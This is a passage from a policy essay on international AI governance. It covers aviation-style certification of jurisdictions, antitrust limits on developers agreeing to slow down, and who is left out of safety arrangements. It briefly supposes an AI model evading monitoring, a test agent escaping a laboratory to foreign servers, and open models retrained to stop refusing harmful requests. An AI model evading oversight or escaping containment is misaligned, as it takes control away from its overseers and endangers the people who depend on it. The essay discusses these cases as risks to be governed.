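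The IAEA has also failed when states did not cooperate. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that routine inspections had missed. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige the five recognized nuclear powers to accept IAEA safeguards, though they have volunteered some sites. Two of those five, the United States and China, are home to most frontier developers, so an AI agency that closely copied the nuclear rules could inspect most of those developers only if their governments volunteered.

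The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, divides the work in a more promising way. It sets minimum safety standards and leaves each country to license and inspect its own airlines. Other countries accept those licences if the standards behind them are high enough. Since 1999 ICAO has audited countries to check whether they have adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for fixing problems.

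Thailand's experience shows why governments take the audits seriously. In June 2015 ICAO publicly flagged a significant safety concern about how Thailand certified its airlines. The American regulator downgraded the country that December, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and rechecked its international airlines, and ICAO removed its warning in October 2017. ICAO identified the problem, but the penalties came from other governments, which control who can land at their airports.

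### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, an August 2023 paper by Robert Trager and 11 co-authors, proposed applying this idea to AI. States would create an International AI Organization to write minimum standards for how governments oversee developers. The organization would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions, and the organization could make both bans a condition of certification.

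Suppose members agree that a government must license every very large training run and inspect how the developer contains its agents. Country A has a frontier developer and has passed a suitable law. The organization's auditors visit and find that the country's regulator has two engineers and has never inspected a run. They refuse the certificate and explain what is missing.

Certified countries then stop importing the developer's models. They also stop importing accounting software from a company in country B, which has its own certificate, because the software is built on one of those models. The software company has to find another model supplier or lose its foreign customers. Chip makers in certified countries stop selling to country A. The developer then has a strong reason to ask its government for more inspectors, and the auditors return once the government has hired them.

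This design deals with several objections to a UN role. The auditors examine a regulator's staff, powers and records, so the developer doesn't have to show its model to foreigners. The organization's staff have to judge whether a regulator is competent, which is easier than outperforming the engineers at OpenAI. The international standards can change slowly while national inspectors keep up with new models. A government also gains less by being lenient, because its companies would then lose their export markets.

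The proposal would be harder to enforce than aviation rules. A customs officer can tell where an aircraft comes from, but not which model helped to write an accounting program. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run the model from a certified country. Exporters might also challenge the bans under trade law. The organization would need reliable ways to verify what a regulator and its developers had done. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey that cites the proposal, covers technical tools for such verification that researchers still have to develop.

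The balance of power is a bigger difficulty. Thailand was a smaller country that could not do without the American market. Under a certification scheme for AI, the United States might be the country without a certificate. Europe, Japan and Australia would then have to give up American models and every foreign product built with them, which could hurt these countries more than it hurt the developers. A few countries have some leverage because they control critical steps in making AI chips, but it is hard to imagine the Netherlands or Taiwan using it against Washington.

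Governments have not adopted the scheme in the three years since, although the Norwegian-Finnish call, the EU's power to keep a model off its market and the American limits on chip exports each resemble a part of it. But the United States limits chip exports to stay ahead of China, not to reward good regulation. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes American membership unlikely for now, though positions can change. The United States introduced the first General Assembly resolution on AI, as Oweke reminded Stokel-Walker.

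A milder version of certification might attract the United States sooner. Certified countries could accept one another's test results, so a developer tested by a competent institute at home would not have to repeat the tests in Britain, the EU and Australia. A country without a certificate would face no ban, but its developers would have to satisfy each foreign regulator separately. American companies would have a commercial reason to want their country certified, and their government could keep its rule that American authorities see American models first. Britain would no longer need early access to every model, provided it trusted the American tests and could see the results.

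## Who is left out of each arrangement

If Britain relied on American test results, it would also be relying on an American choice of what to test for. Every arrangement for AI safety puts somebody in that position, because the rules always affect people who had no part in writing them. This is unfair to the people left out, and it can make everyone less safe, since they may know about dangers that the rule-makers have missed or build models that the rules don't cover.

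### The cartel charge

On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the largest American laboratories of forming a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI is risky and needs guardrails, but objects to a few dominant companies writing safety standards for the whole world while also deciding how fast the technology advances.

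Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it gave three agencies official status, but it never published criteria for others to qualify. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Gomez writes that there were still only three approved agencies 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. He also recalls that European carmakers lobbied for a broad exemption from competition rules in 1985. They argued that cars were so complex and critical to safety that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

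The rating agencies are a useful warning for the Standards Authority, which might certify auditors. Its three founders are choosing its leaders. The Authority could partly address the concern about exclusion by publishing criteria that any developer or auditor could try to meet. But approving more auditors would also give developers more chances to find a lenient one.

Gomez could be right about who should write a common standard, but he has commercial interests here too. Cohere's customers include banks and defence ministries, some of which worry about depending on foreign models. Fortune (2026) described this worry in June, while an American order was keeping two of Anthropic's models offline. Cohere's safety framework also scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined, so Cohere might have to change more than its rivals under a strict common standard.

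Two days after his post, Gomez told an investment summit in Toronto that the answers should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he also wanted global coordination and praised Donald Trump for opposing self-regulation. Two weeks later, Trump signed the White House accord, under which companies mostly police themselves. Trump also opposes global rules.

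Il Foglio's opinion piece *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a company may gain if it voluntarily adopts an expensive safety rule and the state then imposes the rule on everyone, because its rivals must bear the cost too. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The article applies the idea to embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has admitted voluntarily and whom Amodei wants governments to require elsewhere. Another opinion piece, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, says that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. That averages $200 million a year, which few start-ups could afford.

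But a smaller developer would presumably need a smaller team, and a law can exempt it, as California's law exempts smaller developers from its strictest duties. The charge is therefore fairly weak against a rule with a high threshold, and much stronger against one that costs every company the same.

### What competition law lets rivals agree on

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that under his plan developers in democratic countries would also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer trained it further or released it. Developers might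 also agree to limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI systems improve other AI systems.

The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement between developers to slow down as a restriction of output, and that a safety motive would then be unlikely to make it legal. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied that the law doesn't let competitors decide that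 competition itself is harmful.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical warnings from coordinating the pace of development. The table applies this distinction to agreements developers might make.

| What developers might do | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about jailbreaks, attackers and software flaws | Lawful if they leave out prices, costs, customers and business plans |
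| Test models together or agree on what counts as an incident | Usually lawful, but riskier if the result shuts out competitors |
| Decide separately to delay their own models | Lawful, because they have not agreed on anything |
| Agree to delay models or limit training | Legally dangerous, even for the sake of safety |
| Jointly ask Congress for a law that slows everyone | Generally lawful, because courts protect lobbying |

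Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, directed his warning about "moat digging" at companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He stressed that this was his personal opinion.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the same day that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver for those talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. This is compatible with Amodei's request, because a waiver would matter mainly if the companies wanted to slow down together. But by October the request had apparently grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson's suspicion seems more reasonable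 when applied to this broader exemption than to a waiver for conversations.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was flexible enough and offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. The department can also review a planned collaboration in advance, but its approval would not stop customers from suing. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Elon Musk's xAI is now called. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) says the subscribers allege an illegal agreement to slow AI and cite the essay and other executives' public support for it. Public support is weak evidence of an agreement, but a lawsuit like this could make company lawyers wary of legitimate cooperation.

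Companies also lack general guidance on collaborating with competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines in 2024 and began consulting on a replacement only in February 2026, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026).

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited fix, a bill to protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. It would not protect an agreement on pace. Developers would not need such an agreement if Congress told every large developer to slow down. In his essay, Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to set the pace, because it also covers companies that won't cooperate.

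### Businesses that use the models

A deployer is a business that uses an AI model that someone else built. On 19 November, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, John Deere, Pfizer and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. They complain that the US government has mostly consulted the companies that build AI.

In *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*, Mills (2026) quotes John Bailey, an adviser to the council, on the safety risk this creates. Bailey says developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use the models, even though those businesses manage the risk at their end. (The duty to report exists only in some jurisdictions and only for some incidents.) An airline could therefore keep relying on a model for weeks after its developer had told a regulator that the model was evading monitoring.

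Bailey also worries about sudden shutdowns. Businesses are building models into critical systems, so switching one off to remove a danger can create others. Anthropic's customers experienced some of this in June, when they lost access to two models for 18 days. A regulator who consulted only developers and security experts might overlook the problem. If deployers were involved, a rule could require notice and time to switch models when the danger allows it, and reserve immediate shutdown for the worst cases.

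Large American deployers have other ways to be heard. Since July, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has been recruiting companies for an enlarged Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which would share information about AI risks and work with the government. CNA's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks* reports that he has approached more than 40 companies in industries such as banking, energy and water. It also reports that in July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme through which developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies share information about software flaws that AI models find.

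A small hospital or a foreign water company has no comparable access. The council's members also don't represent their own customers and employees, who would suffer from many of the failures. And because the council wants to convince a sceptical public of AI's benefits, it won't necessarily argue for more caution.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

Amodei's plan leaves Chinese developers out at first because coordination would start among democratic countries. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports chip export controls and measures against unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model.

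OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together in April to counter Chinese copying of their models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Some of this copying may be theft, but the companies will find it hard to share sensitive safety information with developers they regard as a security threat. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times as calling Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and keep China out of AI governance.

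The United States and China together hold 90% of the world's computing power, according to Epoch AI figures in Fortune. A norm that only American companies followed would therefore leave out China, the only other country with large resources for frontier development.

Developers that publish their models' weights are also outside most company arrangements, but this can benefit them. Asianet Newsable's *Jamie Dimon Reportedly Wants Banks, Tech Giants, Utilities, And Other Sectors* cites an August Wall Street Journal report that the planned US framework for voluntary government testing would exempt American open-weight models. The Standards Authority isn't expected to cover open models at first either. Their developers would have little say in the rules and few duties under them.

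This is backwards for safety, because tests before release matter more for an open model than for a closed one. OpenAI can watch how people use Astra, block an account or withdraw the model, but a developer that has published its weights can't do any of this with the copies. Open developers should also help write the tests, because a closed developer might assume that safeguards can be repaired after release.

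The closer open models are to the best closed ones, the more a norm kept by a few American companies would miss. If open models trail by a year, anyone could download a model with Astra's hacking skills by September 2027 and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. If they trail by six months, this could happen by March 2027. A norm against releasing such skills widely would still give defenders those months to fix their software, but developers outside the agreement would determine how many months they had.

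Containment norms don't even delay the danger. If a Chinese developer's test agent escaped tomorrow, it could reach a server in Australia regardless of what American companies had promised about their own test agents.

### Countries without a frontier developer

At Bridgetown, Mia Mottley demanded liability for damage and the right to switch off a model her government has bought. She and American deployers both want more control over systems they depend on and did not build. Her demand is compatible with the deployers' fear of a kill switch, because they are afraid that somebody else will use it without warning them, and she wants to hold it herself. A purchase contract could give Barbados the right to stop using a model and also require the seller to give notice before withdrawing it.

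The Scientific Panel's case for testing models in local languages applies to the Caribbean as well as Africa. According to Berliner Zeitung, Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. He also said that more than 1,000 languages have the basis to catch up.

High-income countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes about two dozen countries as low-income, so even if each of the six teams is in a different country, roughly three-quarters of low-income countries have none. This can hurt other countries too, since attackers, and perhaps escaped AI agents, can use poorly defended computers as a base.

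The World Bank counts Barbados as high-income, so it is not among the poorest states. Small states mainly lack bargaining power, while the poorest also lack people who could act on a warning. A vote on the rules would therefore help Barbados more than it would help a country with nobody to receive an incident report.

The White House accord offers neither group anything directly. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing penalties. The European-led coalitions are more open. Kenya and South Africa were among the first to sign the Norwegian-Finnish call, and Sierra Leone has joined the Paris Call. Signing a text is different from drafting it, but these governments can at least try to influence what the coalitions do next.

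### Who takes part in the UN's meetings

The UN has the opposite problem, in that nearly every government is a member but developers don't have to take part. Several technology companies nevertheless have people on the ITU's AI commission, and Stokel-Walker reports that more than 1,000 stakeholder organizations took part in the first Global Dialogue. Sam Altman and Amodei also spoke to the Security Council. In November Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, addressed the Bridgetown summit by video and admitted that AI sometimes moves faster than safety. Tony Oweke's complaint that technology companies have not taken part meaningfully is therefore too strong if it means that they stay away.

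Oweke may still be right about meaningful participation. A large attendance figure doesn't show how many frontier developers sent people who could make commitments for their company, and giving a speech takes much less effort than negotiating a definition of an incident. A better test would be whether the companies send engineers when the Dialogue's co-chairs consult on common understandings before the May meeting.

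The Security Council's September session on AI drew a different criticism. The former OECD official who wrote in IPS Journal complained that, apart from state representatives, no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South spoke. Xinhua's account fits most of this criticism. It names four outside speakers, all men: the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and Yoshua Bengio. Whether civil society was left out depends on how one counts Bengio, who founded the non-profit LawZero but also co-chairs a UN panel. Hugging Face is an AI company too, although it spoke partly as a victim.

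The official suggested inviting the Panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa. As a journalist from the Philippines, she could have filled several of these gaps. The official also thought the discussion had neglected harms that are already happening, such as discrimination by algorithms and online violence against women. This was partly because the Council's mandate is limited to peace and security. But when most of the speakers at a session are people who build AI, the discussion is likely to focus on the dangers they study.

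The Bridgetown meeting had a broader guest list. Global Issues reported beforehand that the UN expected industry leaders, heads of safety institutes, Panel members, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. But there was no text to negotiate, so the guests did not have to agree on any rules.

### Wide membership or demanding rules

The best argument for wide membership is that danger can come from whoever is left out. Developers may move to countries with weaker rules, an agent may escape from a laboratory that never signed, and a government can't act on a warning it doesn't receive. Governments may also resist even a good rule if they had no part in writing it. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute thinks the UN still matters partly because no other forum brings together so many countries.

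The best argument for a small group is that its members can agree on rules worth enforcing. Stokel-Walker notes that governments at the UN talk at cross purposes, and that some countries gain more than others from faster AI development. A text that all of them accept may require very little of anyone. The most dangerous models also come from a few companies, so strict rules for those companies could improve safety more than weak global rules would.

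An invented example shows when each side is right. Suppose four of ten developers would accept a strict rule that cuts the danger from their models by 80%, while all ten would accept a weak rule that cuts it by 30%. If the four leaders account for 70% of the total danger, the strict rule is better because it reduces the total by 56%, compared with 30% for the weak rule. If the others catch up and the leaders' share falls to 30%, the strict rule reduces the total by only 24%, and the weak rule is better.

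This suggests starting with a strict rule for the leaders, widening it before the others catch up, and varying the membership by task. Incident warnings should go to every country from the start, because adding a recipient doesn't weaken the warning. Limits on dangerous capabilities can begin with fewer members if non-members can see the criteria for joining and comment on the rules.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is a precedent for an agreement that starts with some countries and later includes the rest. About two dozen countries signed it in 1987, and every UN member eventually joined. It set binding cuts and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join, and a fund added in 1990 made joining affordable for developing countries. But the United States, a leading producer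 of the chemicals, supported the treaty from the beginning.
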